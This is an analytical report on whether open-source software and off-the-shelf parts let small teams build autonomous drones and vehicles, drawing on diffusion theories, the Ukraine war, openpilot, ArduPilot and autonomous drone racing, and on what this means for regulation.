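# Have Open-Source and Off-the-Shelf Parts Made Capable Autonomous Systems Easy to Build? The Evidence and Its Meaning for Regulation

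## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions for at least part of a task, without a person steering it. Examples range from robot vacuum cleaners to self-driving cars. For decades, most autonomous drones and vehicles came from military programmes and large companies, which had to develop much of the equipment themselves. Shops now sell small sensors and processors cheaply, developers give away software for flying drones, and roboticists publish their methods openly.

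The claim is therefore that a small team can now use purchased parts and downloaded code to build autonomous machines that once required a large state or company programme. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) state it in close to its strongest form in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*. They write that making do-it-yourself mobile weapons from open designs and shop-bought components is "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin directs a programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

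The claim matters to regulators because many controls on dangerous technology apply to a few large makers. An official can license a missile factory, inspect it and ask where its products went. If small teams can buy and download what only states could once develop, rules aimed at large makers miss most of the builders. But the claim can support opposite policies. A government that accepts it might want to restrict open code and papers before matters get worse, or might conclude that restriction comes too late to help. The choice depends on what exactly has become easy and for whom, and the word "capable" leaves much of that unclear.

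### The parts, and who can get them

The example here is a drone because most of the evidence concerns drones, but a robot car or a boat is made up of the same six parts. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, a beginner's guide to a widely used free autopilot, covers most of these parts.

The vehicle is the frame with its motors and battery. Some sensors measure the machine's own tilt, heading, height and position, usually using satellite navigation for position. Others, such as cameras, capture its surroundings. The work of the onboard computer is often split between a flight controller, which reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors to keep the drone stable, and a companion computer, which usually runs Linux and does heavier work such as analysing video. Control software, or the autopilot, runs on the flight controller and can take off, land and carry out a stored mission. Perception software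 turns camera images into something the machine can act on, such as an outline around a shape and the probability that it is a truck. Communications connect the drone to a person on the ground, who follows it on a screen and can change the plan.

Anyone can buy the vehicle, the computers, the radios and most of the sensors. Control software is free and better than hobby-grade. The developers of ArduPilot, another free autopilot, list NASA, Intel and Boeing's drone subsidiary Insitu among the organisations that use it for testing and development.

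Perception is only partly easy to build. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that general tools for recognising objects in images are free and that Ukrainian engineers build on them to save time and money. But a model that recognises one particular kind of object, in bad light or under snow, needs images that someone has gathered, sorted and labelled. Experts told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026) that preparing these images can be among the most expensive and slowest parts of the work. Good thermal cameras are expensive too.

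Builders must then make the parts work together, and they can buy only part of that work. Ukrainian firms sell ready-made guidance modules, each a small chip with its software and sometimes a camera, that fit many different vehicles. But Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, told Euromaidan Press that the image-matching network is "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well".

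### Open source, open weights and dual use

Open source means software or hardware designs that anyone may download, use and change. PX4, a typical example, has a licence that lets people modify the code and sell the result with few conditions. A foundation holds its trademarks so that no single company owns the name or controls the project's direction. Open-source designs are difficult to regulate because there is no sale to license, there is no list of customers, and copies survive if the maintainers take the original down.

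An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. Its developer may keep the training data private or attach conditions to the model's use, so an open-weight model may not be open source. Because the model runs on the user's own computer, the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. Righetti and Boulanin cite press reports of military use of Meta's Llama models in both the United States and China.

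Freely available work is not always easy to reuse. Building a system from a theoretical paper requires nearly all the engineering to be done from scratch, while a mature software package requires little further work. Righetti and Boulanin add that data and algorithms without proper testing and documentation can be hard to reuse even for technical experts. They treat openness as a matter of degree, with options such as staged release between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

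"Dual-use" has two senses, and people switch between them. In export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. ROS, a free software toolkit for robots, fits this sense because it began with civilian purposes and developers of military robots now work with a version called ROS-M. In wider debates, the term covers anything with a good or harmless purpose that someone can turn to a harmful one, whether or not the harm is military. An open-source surgical robot that somebody misuses to injure people would be dual-use only in the wider sense. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the wider sense and point out that military use is not necessarily misuse. A rule written with one sense in mind can therefore apply to the wrong people if it is read in the other.

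### Five steps of autonomy

Drones described as "autonomous" vary widely in how much of a task they handle themselves. Marra and McNeil (2013), writing in a Harvard law journal, place machines on a spectrum based on how often an operator has to step in, how much uncertainty in its surroundings the machine tolerates, and how assertive it is, meaning roughly how free it is to change its own plan. A coarser scale is enough to sort the evidence on small teams.

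1. Remote control. A person steers throughout, and the software at most keeps the vehicle level. The first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small drone that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, belongs here in its basic form.
2. Following set waypoints. The vehicle travels through a stored list of positions and performs simple commands on the way, such as taking a photograph. Free software already does this, as ArduPilot's *Auto Mode* documentation explains, provided the vehicle has satellite positioning or some substitute for it.
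3. Terminal guidance. A person selects a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch. The drone can then finish its run even if electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio and satellite-navigation signals, cuts the pilot off.
4. Choosing targets or goals. The machine searches and selects for itself. The American military's definition of an autonomous weapon sits at this step: a system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
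5. Acting in a group. Several machines divide the work among themselves. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Ukrainian squads of drones that settle among themselves which one attacks first and when. In principle a group can do this with targets that people have picked, so step 5 does not always include step 4.

Many so-called "AI drones" are at step 3. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that what exists now is "task-level autonomy", such as terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, likewise found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target.

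It is harder to establish whether anyone has used step 4 in combat. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Gerald Mako, Small Wars Journal, 2026) discusses a report that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications in mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the decision. The account comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even if the account is accurate, a single test would not amount to routine use. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), McAuliffe wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield.

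Loose wording adds to the confusion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says both that no one has fielded full autonomy on board a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The 2025 CSIS study found that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy and that its military often applied the word to anything uncrewed. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so even the best-known official definition may change. News that a small workshop has built an autonomous drone therefore means little until one knows which step the drone reached, because being able to download step 2 for free is not evidence about step 4.

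### Six barriers

A barrier is whatever keeps an actor from having a capability, and this report distinguishes six kinds. Money is the cost of developing a system, buying its parts and replacing what crashes. Skill is what the builders and operators must know how to do, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from one another rather than from written instructions. Time is how long the work takes, and it matters most when an opponent is working too. Organisation is the ability to coordinate people with different jobs. Bondar and Mande estimate that three to six people are involved when one FPV drone hits a target, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. Supply is access to enough parts. Permission is the law, licence or order that lets the actor go ahead.

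One of these barriers can fall while another does not. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas training had once required extensive flight hours. The skill barrier for operators fell steeply, but during the same war China banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, which made them harder to obtain.

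A barrier can also move from one person to another. Software that recognises targets reduces the skill the pilot needs, but somebody has to label the images, train the model, and retrain it when the enemy repaints its vehicles. The drone also needs a better camera and a faster computer, which raise its price and leave less room for everything else it carries. So a study that measures how quickly novices learn to fly may miss most of the skill the system requires.

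Permission differs from the other five because a regulator sets it directly, and it holds back only those who respect the law or fear its enforcement. For states, it may matter more than engineering. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, argues that how far armed forces take autonomy depends less on technical obstacles than on what they are willing to do and think right.

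### Three versions of the claim

"Small teams can build it" may refer to a prototype, a dependable system or a sustained capability, and the evidence differs for each. A prototype is a system that has worked at least once under conditions its builders chose. A dependable system is one that its builders have shown to work at a known rate under the conditions in which it will be used. A sustained capability is the ability to produce and operate many dependable systems and keep them working against an opponent who adapts. Each later section specifies which of the three its evidence concerns.

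Making a prototype dependable is harder than it looks, because the failure rates of its parts compound. Taken literally, Streem's remark means that a drone has 36 elements that must all work. Assuming for simplicity that each fails independently, a drone whose elements each work 99 percent of the time will work about 70 percent of the time (0.99^36). If each element works 95 percent of the time, the drone will work about 16 percent of the time (0.95^36). Real faults are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a team with the less reliable drone would get a good flight about once in six attempts, and a video of that flight would look just like a video of the more reliable drone.

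Which version of the claim should concern a regulator depends on the harm. A lone attacker may need only a prototype and may accept that it will probably fail. A delivery company needs a dependable system before it should be allowed to fly over a town. An army that wants to hold a front line with drones needs a sustained capability, as does an armed group that hopes to fight that army for more than a few weeks.

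The RUSI researchers draw a similar line, though they sort autonomous weapons by sophistication. The first category is home-made weapons built from commercial technology. The researchers consider these within reach of non-state groups, but often fragile and individually little threat to a modern military, although simple systems in large numbers could still cause trouble. The second category is finished weapons on the arms market, which anyone with enough money can buy, and the third is "boutique" systems that only a few countries are developing. An armed group that buys a finished weapon has not built one, so the purchase does not support the claim about small teams, even if it worries a regulator just as much.

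On a close reading, Righetti and Boulanin's sentence about any motivated individual or group is a claim about prototypes. It is about making mobile weapons and does not specify a success rate or a level of autonomy, so a drone that a person steers by radio the whole way would satisfy it.

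## Theories of how military and dual-use technology spreads

Once the parts of an autonomous system are cheap, other barriers determine who ends up with a working one. Scholars of international security disagree about how high those barriers are, and drones have been their main test case for more than a decade. Some expect commercial technology to give accurate weapons to weak states and some armed groups, while others expect the need for skill, organisation and supporting equipment to keep real military power with a few rich countries.

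### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who held a Pentagon post on emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, named the argument that barriers are falling "precise mass". *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) uses the term for an era in which uncrewed systems are accurate yet cheap enough to deploy in large numbers.

Horowitz and Schwartz first explain why precision strike, the ability to find a distant target and hit it with very few weapons, stayed with the United States for so long. A country that wanted it needed satellites or aircraft to find targets, ships or aircraft to carry weapons, and the guided weapons themselves. Most of this equipment was very expensive, and using it well took highly trained people and new doctrine (an armed force's agreed way of fighting). Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on eight technologies,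 including ballistic missiles, submarines and satellites, and found a strong American lead going back to at least the late 1980s.

In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Horowitz argues that essentially any country, and sometimes a sophisticated militant group such as the Houthis in Yemen, can now carry out some form of precision strike. He gives three reasons. Precision guidance is about fifty years old, and the knowledge of how to build it has spread. Commercial manufacturers supply parts that only military factories once made. Artificial intelligence and autonomy add to both, though he notes that launching a precise weapon doesn't require a chatbot.

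Low prices also reduce how reliable a weapon has to be. Horowitz estimates that the one-way drones the Houthis fired at ships in the Red Sea cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, and that the missiles the US Navy fired back cost about $2 million each. He and Schwartz argue that users of such drones can accept a success rate of 10 or 20 percent. At the Houthi prices and a 10 percent success rate, one hit costs the attacker $200,000 to $500,000 on average, less than a single defending missile.

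However, none of these examples involves a small team working alone. The Houthis used Iranian technology, including copies they made themselves, and Ukraine, which Horowitz and Schwartz also cite, is a state with a national drone industry. Precise mass is a theory about weak states and well-supported armed groups. It lends some support to the claim about small teams because anyone can buy the same cheap parts, but a small team does not have a sponsor like Iran.

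### Barriers that cheap parts leave standing

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the opposing case in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). In the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced by Anderson (2014) in *Readings*, they assumed, as the other side does, that advanced components were cheap and easy to get, but argued that drone warfare would still be difficult.

They gave two reasons. First, making a combat-effective drone takes laboratories, test and production facilities, and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries. Second, using the drone takes people and infrastructure. In The Diplomat's *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), an excerpt from the article, they estimated that one large American drone, such as the Reaper, needs 300 to 600 highly skilled staff on the ground. An air force also needs communications satellites to control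 such an aircraft beyond the horizon, and command centres that can pass on what its cameras see. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, in their judgement, worked out how to exploit them fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006.

The Gillis tested both reasons on surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to crash into. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. Their most telling case is France. As they recount in The Diplomat, French governments funded several programmes from the late 1990s onward to match American and Israeli long-range surveillance drones, but all of them failed, and France bought the Reaper in 2013.

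This is good evidence about large, long-range aircraft, but it applies poorly to a quadcopter that a soldier flies over the next field. Such a quadcopter needs no satellite, and CSIS estimates that an FPV drone needs three to six people rather than hundreds.

After drones had played a prominent part in several wars, the Gillis and three co-authors returned to the question in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022). They argue that since the 1960s, radars and guided missiles have made air warfare a contest between hiding and finding. Aircraft, including drones, have little to hide behind in the sky, so they survive against a capable enemy only if jammers, decoys and other forces first blind or destroy its air defences. Calcara and colleagues reason that if drones had revolutionized war, they would suffer few losses to air defences, weaker sides would rely on them more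 than stronger ones, and close combat would fade.

The civil war in Libya offers something close to a controlled comparison of armed drones with and without supporting systems. Turkey sent the government in Tripoli twelve armed drones between May and July 2019, and the rival army, which had Russian-made air defence missiles, all but wiped them out within a few months. In November Turkey added missile batteries and jammers. The jammers blinded the rival army's air defences, so the government's drones could strike again. The government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used drones to great effect, but alongside Turkish electronic warfare units, artillery and special forces. Armenia, the weaker side, turned to ballistic missiles.

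The Libyan comparison is strong evidence that support matters, since the same side flew the same kind of drone with opposite results. The test of whether drones help the weak is less convincing, because a weak army can gain a great deal from drones even if its richer opponent has more of them. The study also covers only drones heavier than 600 kilograms, and outsiders made, supplied and operated every drone in the Libyan campaign, so the study offers little evidence on what anyone can build from purchased parts. It acknowledges that drones succeeded in conventional wars where some sceptics had expected them to fail.

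### Complexity and tacit knowledge

The Gillis argue more broadly in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that a rising power can't close a military gap by copying the leader as cheaply now as it could in 1900, because weapons have become so much more complex. Many scholars had assumed that copying was a cheap way to catch up.

The interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) explains why modern weapons are hard to copy. They have hundreds of thousands of components and work under extreme conditions, so a tiny fault, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or an error in the flight software, can destroy them. A country that wants to copy one therefore needs a much broader industrial and scientific base than earlier imitators did. The components must work together, and a part that is perfect in one aircraft can cause trouble in another. Stolen designs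 also leave out much of the know-how, which thousands of engineers and workers carry in their heads.

Their two cases are Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* in the years before the First World War, and China, which tried to match American stealth fighters with its J-20. Foreign investment, open trade and large-scale espionage should have made copying easier for China than for Germany. Yet according to Mauro Gilli, China's most advanced aircraft engines were still exploding in ground tests in 2019, after it had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade.

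The argument continued in the same journal in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), which contains letters from the two critics and a reply from the Gillis. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) describes a separate debate, in which Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Both sides can be right, since the Gillis measure China's distance from the leader and Farley its rise in rank. The Chinese case has since become weaker support for the Gillis, as Horowitz and Schwartz judged by the end of 2024 that China could deliver weapons on a par with America's in many areas. However, the Gillis had argued only that imitation had become slow and costly, not that it was impossible.

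Horowitz's interview suggests that he disagrees with them less about stealth aircraft than about other technologies. He says stealth is expensive and complicated and has no commercial market, so armed forces must pay for all the research. He expects the first country to master such a technology to keep a large advantage. By contrast, makers of phones, cameras and toys have already paid for much of the research behind small drones.

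*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, gives the fullest account of the know-how that stolen documents leave out. They define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, so that a stranger can learn it from a document. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. It therefore spreads between countries mainly when people move, and it can disappear if a generation stops practising. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that this could happen to nuclear weapons design. The Gillis applied the idea to advanced drones in War on the Rocks, quoting the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

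Knowledge gained through experience can be bought when it is built into a product. Engineers needed years of experience to design a flight controller that keeps a drone steady, but the customer can use it without learning what they knew. Open-source code is similar, because a computer can run it whether or not the user understands it. The customer still lacks the skill to make the parts work together and to find out why they have stopped working. The Gillis' point about integration therefore still applies to cheap parts, but less strongly, because the makers of hobby electronics and free autopilots design their products to fit together, while an engine from one fighter is not designed to fit another.

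### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), written well before his work on precise mass, Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial and organisational demands. The financial demand depends on how much each unit costs and whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational demand depends on how much an armed force must change its structure, training and habits to use the innovation. He called the ability to meet both demands adoption capacity. An organisation has more organisational capital, his term for the resource that makes change possible, if it spends on experiments, defines its main task broadly and is young enough to have few entrenched interests.

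In Horowitz's account, an innovation's financial cost and the organisational change it requires vary separately. Aircraft carriers were very expensive and forced navies to reorganise around flying, so very few countries adopted them properly. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less change from existing military organisations, so wealth and industry mattered more. Suicide bombing was cheap but organisationally disruptive, and some long-established armed groups with settled methods never adopted it, while newer groups did. Horowitz expects innovations that are both cheap and easy to absorb to spread quickly and give nobody a lasting lead.

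On this theory, cheap parts reduce the money needed for small drones but leave much of the organisational demand in place. Horowitz can therefore say both that nearly everyone has access to precise weapons and that the armed forces that reorganise best will win. His view is also closer to the Gillis' than the titles of their articles suggest. They agree that organisation is a barrier but disagree about whether it holds back poorer actors more than richer ones.

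### Access and performance

Lowering the barrier to a technology does not necessarily bring newcomers closer to the leaders. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued this about AI in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). When the same money buys more computing, or better algorithms get more out of each computation, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect). Anyone who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model (the performance effect).

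A made-up example shows how the two combine. Suppose the quality of a system, S, rises by 10 points whenever a builder's money buys ten times as much:

S = 10 × log₁₀(b × e)

Here b is the builder's budget in dollars and e is how many times as much a dollar buys now as it did at the start, so e starts at 1. A newcomer with $10,000 scores 40 and a leader with $1 million scores 60. A task requires 50, so only the leader can do it. If costs then fall to a tenth, e becomes 10. The newcomer now scores 50 and can do the task, while the leader scores 70, so the gap is still 20 points.

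The result changes if quality has a ceiling. Suppose no system can score above 55, whatever it costs. When costs fall, the leader stays at 55 and the newcomer climbs from 40 to 50, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. Some real tasks have a ceiling like this. Once a drone can show what is behind a hill, for example, a much more expensive one adds little. But getting past jammers that the enemy keeps improving has no such ceiling.

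If a regulator is worried that a lone attacker can do a certain amount of harm, the access effect matters, even if the best armies have improved too. If the worry is the balance between armies, the gap matters. Pilz, Heim and Brown also point out that the biggest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before it becomes affordable to everyone else.

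### RUSI's three classes of autonomous weapon

RUSI's researchers add a further condition, arguing that an autonomous weapon spreads only if it gives its user an "adoption advantage". The weapon must do a job at least as well as people or existing weapons, do it more cheaply, and be easy enough to develop and deploy to justify the effort. This advantage is much harder to achieve for an army with good artillery than for an armed group with none. Russian gunners in Ukraine could already fire accurately within five minutes of a drone finding a target, and most of that time went on loading, aiming and the flight of the shell, so automation could save little time.

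The researchers rate homemade, ready-made and high-end weapons by how likely each class is to spread and how much harm would follow. Homemade weapons rank highest for spread and lowest for harm. High-end weapons, which cost billions to develop and are closely guarded by their owners, are the least likely to spread but could do the most to upset relations between major powers. Ready-made weapons are in between on both counts, and RUSI expects many more countries to have them. Six countries already use Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar signals and attacks their source.

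The researchers' evidence that individuals can master the homemade class is that several people have built cat flaps that stay locked when a camera sees the cat carrying prey. One of them learned to code for the purpose. This is fair evidence that an amateur can get image recognition to work for a single cat at a single door. But the researchers think that gathering training data for every target a weapon might meet is probably beyond small states and armed groups, except in very limited settings. They also doubt that an armed group could buy and convert very large numbers of drones without attracting notice.

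These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, based on published sources and interviews with three experts. As the researchers acknowledge, they also use a broad definition of an autonomous weapon that includes weapons that cannot tell one kind of target from another. A crude device can meet that definition, so weapons in the homemade class look easier to build than they would if they had to choose targets well.

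### Where the theories part, and how the 2016 forecast fared

The theories predict different early adopters of small drones. According to the Gillis' 2016 articles, the richest and most advanced armed forces should be the ones to benefit. Precise mass implies wide adoption, including by poor countries. Adoption-capacity theory implies that, for a cheap weapon, wealth should matter little and flexibility a great deal, so armies at war and young armed groups should adopt it before rich armies at peace. Events fit adoption-capacity theory best. By late 2024, Ukraine, which ranks around 135th in the world in income per head, could build millions of drones a year. At that time, Horowitz and Schwartz estimated that the Pentagon was spending only a tiny part of its budget on such weapons.

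The theories also differ on what happens when defences improve. Calcara and colleagues expect unsupported drones to stop mattering because so many will be lost. On the precise-mass view, losses matter only if they cost more than the hits are worth. Ukraine was reportedly losing ten thousand drones a month in 2024 and kept using them, which favours the precise-mass view for small drones. The Libyan losses favour Calcara and colleagues' view for large drones, which nobody can replace in such numbers.

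The Gillis stated their forecast plainly, so it can be checked more closely. They were right that drones would be vulnerable to simple countermeasures, including rifle fire and jamming. They were also right that learning to use drones well takes time and organisation, and that having a few drones proves little about an army.

Their central prediction, that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate", was wrong. They were also wrong that the spread of drones with limited range and sensors hardly mattered for international stability. They doubted Turkey's ability to produce its own version of the American Predator and the reliability of Iran's drones. Three years later Turkish drones were being used in combat in Libya, and Russia has since launched thousands of Iranian-designed ones at Ukraine. In March 2019, Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded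 away. The Libyan campaign began the next month, and by November it had included more than 1,040 recorded drone strikes.

They also argued that armed groups did not need sophisticated drones because mortars and car bombs were better value. According to RUSI, Islamic State fighters in Mosul used drones in 2016 to coordinate mortar and car bomb attacks. The comparison left out the possibility that a cheap drone makes the older weapons more effective.

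Two assumptions seem to account for most of the errors. The Gillis expected a useful drone to be too valuable to lose, so they treated vulnerability as close to a disqualification. They also expected it to depend on a radio link to a human operator, and since most countries have no communications satellites, they thought most drones would be confined to about 100 kilometres from their operators. Anderson, commenting on their draft in 2014, anticipated that the links would come under attack and that this would create pressure to automate. A drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no link, so it avoids a barrier that the Gillis considered among the hardest to overcome.

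## What small teams have rebuilt, and at what cost

The theories differ on how much expertise still matters once parts are cheap. Published rebuilds test this directly, because each lets us compare a small team's machine with an earlier, larger programme. Most of the machines below are prototypes. ArduPilot and the driving software openpilot have had enough use to count as more than prototypes, though they do simpler jobs.

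### From a desert race to a dashboard device

In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across the Mojave Desert fastest. None of the 15 finalists finished. The best vehicle drove about seven and a half miles, according to R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage*.

DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005. Of the 195 teams that applied, 23 reached the start line and five completed the 132-mile course. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour. A team backed by the Gray Insurance Company finished 37 minutes later, more than five hours ahead of the last finisher, a military truck. So newcomers from outside robotics could sometimes keep up with leading laboratories before most of today's cheap parts existed.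 The entrants paid for their own vehicles, so the prize is a poor measure of what the race cost.

The best-known small-team successor on the road is openpilot, free driving software from the American company comma.ai. It is a Level 2 system, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The software keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, and a camera facing the driver triggers an alert if the driver looks away or falls asleep. It runs on the comma four, a dashboard device with a Qualcomm processor designed for phones. RoboHorizon's *Comma Four Shrinks ADAS Hardware, Keeps $999 Price* (2025) describes the device as a fifth of the size of its predecessor, with the same computing power.

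By February 2026, comma.ai's compatibility list, *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*, covered cars from many manufacturers, though openpilot's limits vary by model. On the Acura ILX, it works only above 26 miles an hour and may not manage tight turns. Owners of unlisted cars can often add support themselves if they can program. In 2020 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, ranked openpilot first among 18 driver-assistance systems, ahead of Cadillac's and Tesla's.

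A small company therefore matched the driver-assistance systems of large carmakers. But it did not build a driverless car, and a service such as Waymo's robotaxis, which has no supervising driver, is much harder to build. The $999 price also excludes the most expensive part of the system, the car, which already has motors that turn the steering wheel and brakes that a computer can apply. Openpilot sends commands to them. By mid-2025 users had driven more than 100 million miles with the device installed, by comma.ai's count, and the software was driving for about 56 percent of them. This is strong evidence that people find it useful, but it shows little about how often the software would crash alone, because a driver was there to correct it.

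How comma.ai distributes openpilot also matters to regulators. The company first planned to sell a finished product. In October 2016 the American road-safety regulator asked it for safety information, and its founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product and released the software for free the following month. The company now sells the device, and buyers install the software by typing in a web address, according to *openpilot*, the project's GitHub page. They can install anyone else's version of the code the same way.

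### Free autopilots and an open racing drone

ArduPilot began in 2007 as a hobby project of Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, whose first autopilot used a Lego robotics kit. The software now controls planes, helicopters, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. When Ukraine used it in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Anderson commented that it had "launched from my basement 18 years ago", according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

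ArduPilot is good evidence that a newcomer can start with a dependable autopilot for waypoint flight, but weaker evidence that a small team can build one, since hundreds of volunteers and companies improved the code over 18 years. Users get that work free, but only for the tasks the contributors had in mind, which mostly did not include fast flight close to obstacles without satellite navigation.

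*Agilicious* (Foehn, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022) explains that governments had funded million-dollar projects on fast autonomous flight, but only a small number of groups had the skills to build suitable drones. The eleven researchers, at the University of Zurich, published a complete hardware and software design so that others could skip that work. Their drone, built mostly with parts from shops that supply hobby drone racers, weighs 750 grams, reaches 131 km/h and can produce about five times its own weight in thrust. The aircraft from one of the earlier projects, the US government's Fast Lightweight Autonomy programme, managed about 2.4 times.

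Agilicious clearly beats its predecessor in raw performance, but its fastest demonstrations, at 60 to 70 km/h, relied on outside tracking. Thirty-six cameras around a 30-by-30-metre hall tracked the drone and sent it precise position measurements 400 times a second. When the team tested the drone finding its position with its own cameras, they flew it at 18 to 25 km/h. Foehn and colleagues wrote that camera-based flight at the limit had not yet reached the level of professional pilots.

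The paper gives no total cost for the parts, which were probably a small share of the expense anyway. Three public grants supported the work. One was AgileFlight, which the team also names among the earlier million-dollar projects. The cheap open design is therefore partly a product of that expensive programme, and a poor example of a small team replacing one.

### Racing against champions

Drone racing gives the clearest measurements of progress because course times allow a direct comparison with people. Human racers steer first-person-view (FPV) drones through a series of gates, and *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) traces how autonomous drones caught up with them.

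| Year | Event | Top speed of best autonomous drone | Who controlled the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Contest at a robotics conference | 2 km/h | Organisers |
| 2019 | Contest at the same conference | 9 km/h | Organisers |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot, $1 million prize | 33 km/h | Organisers |
| 2022 | Swift against three champions | about 80 km/h | The researchers |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi race, $1 million prize | about 100 km/h | Organisers |

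The arms company Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League launched the AlphaPilot autonomous drone racing competition in 2019, and a team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won. The two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. The runners-up, from Zurich, wrote in their paper *AlphaPilot* that autonomous drones were still far from matching human pilots in speed, versatility and robustness.

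Three years later the Zurich laboratory built Swift, a racing drone described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on Agilicious. Swift estimated its position from its own camera and motion sensor, and corrected the estimate whenever a neural network detected the corners of a gate at a known position. A second network turned the estimate into flight commands. The researchers trained this second network in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with higher scores for moving quickly towards the next gate.

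A network that flies well in simulation can crash in the real world because a simulation never quite matches reality. The team flew the real drone around the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded its exact position. They measured how far the drone's own estimates and movements differed from the simulated ones, added those errors to the simulation and retrained the network.

In June 2022, the University of Zurich raced Swift against three human champions on a purpose-built track in a hangar near the city. The champions had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. Unlike people, it couldn't recover from a crash. A change in the lighting could also make it fail, because it depended on the track looking as it had in training.

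*On Your Own* (2025) also shows the advantage of a familiar hall. Its drone beat professional pilots in an arena with tracking cameras but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without them.

The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 removed this advantage. The organisers built the drones, laid out the track and barred teams from using outside tracking systems, changing the track or measuring it precisely. Each drone carried one ordinary camera and a motion sensor. Delft's drone won the main time trial, then beat three human world champions in a knockout contest.

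The nine-person Delft team used the gates in place of a motion-capture hall. Because the gates had a known size and shape, the software could calculate how they should appear to the camera from any position and compare this with the actual image. After a crash or repair had shifted the camera, the team flew a safe lap and the software adjusted its settings until the calculated gates matched the ones in the images. The team also trained the controller on thousands of simulated drones with different properties, varying some by 50 percent, so that the real drone would fall within the range covered in training. This lowers the barrier to building such a drone, because skill replaced an expensive piece of equipment and the team has published its data and code.

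But the results also show that a winning prototype can be far from dependable. The team trained several controllers, some fast and some cautious. The most reliable completed 38 of 43 flights, or 88 percent, and the team attributed most of the failures to development or hardware problems. The one that won the time trial completed five of seven. With so few flights, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 36 and 92 percent, by a standard statistical estimate. In the final against a human pilot, the organisers' table has no finishing time for either competitor.

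The simulation predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not model the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. A team that tests mostly in simulation could therefore know its drone's speed without knowing how often it will fail. The drone also could not see other drones. When four drones raced at once, it flew into another and finished third.

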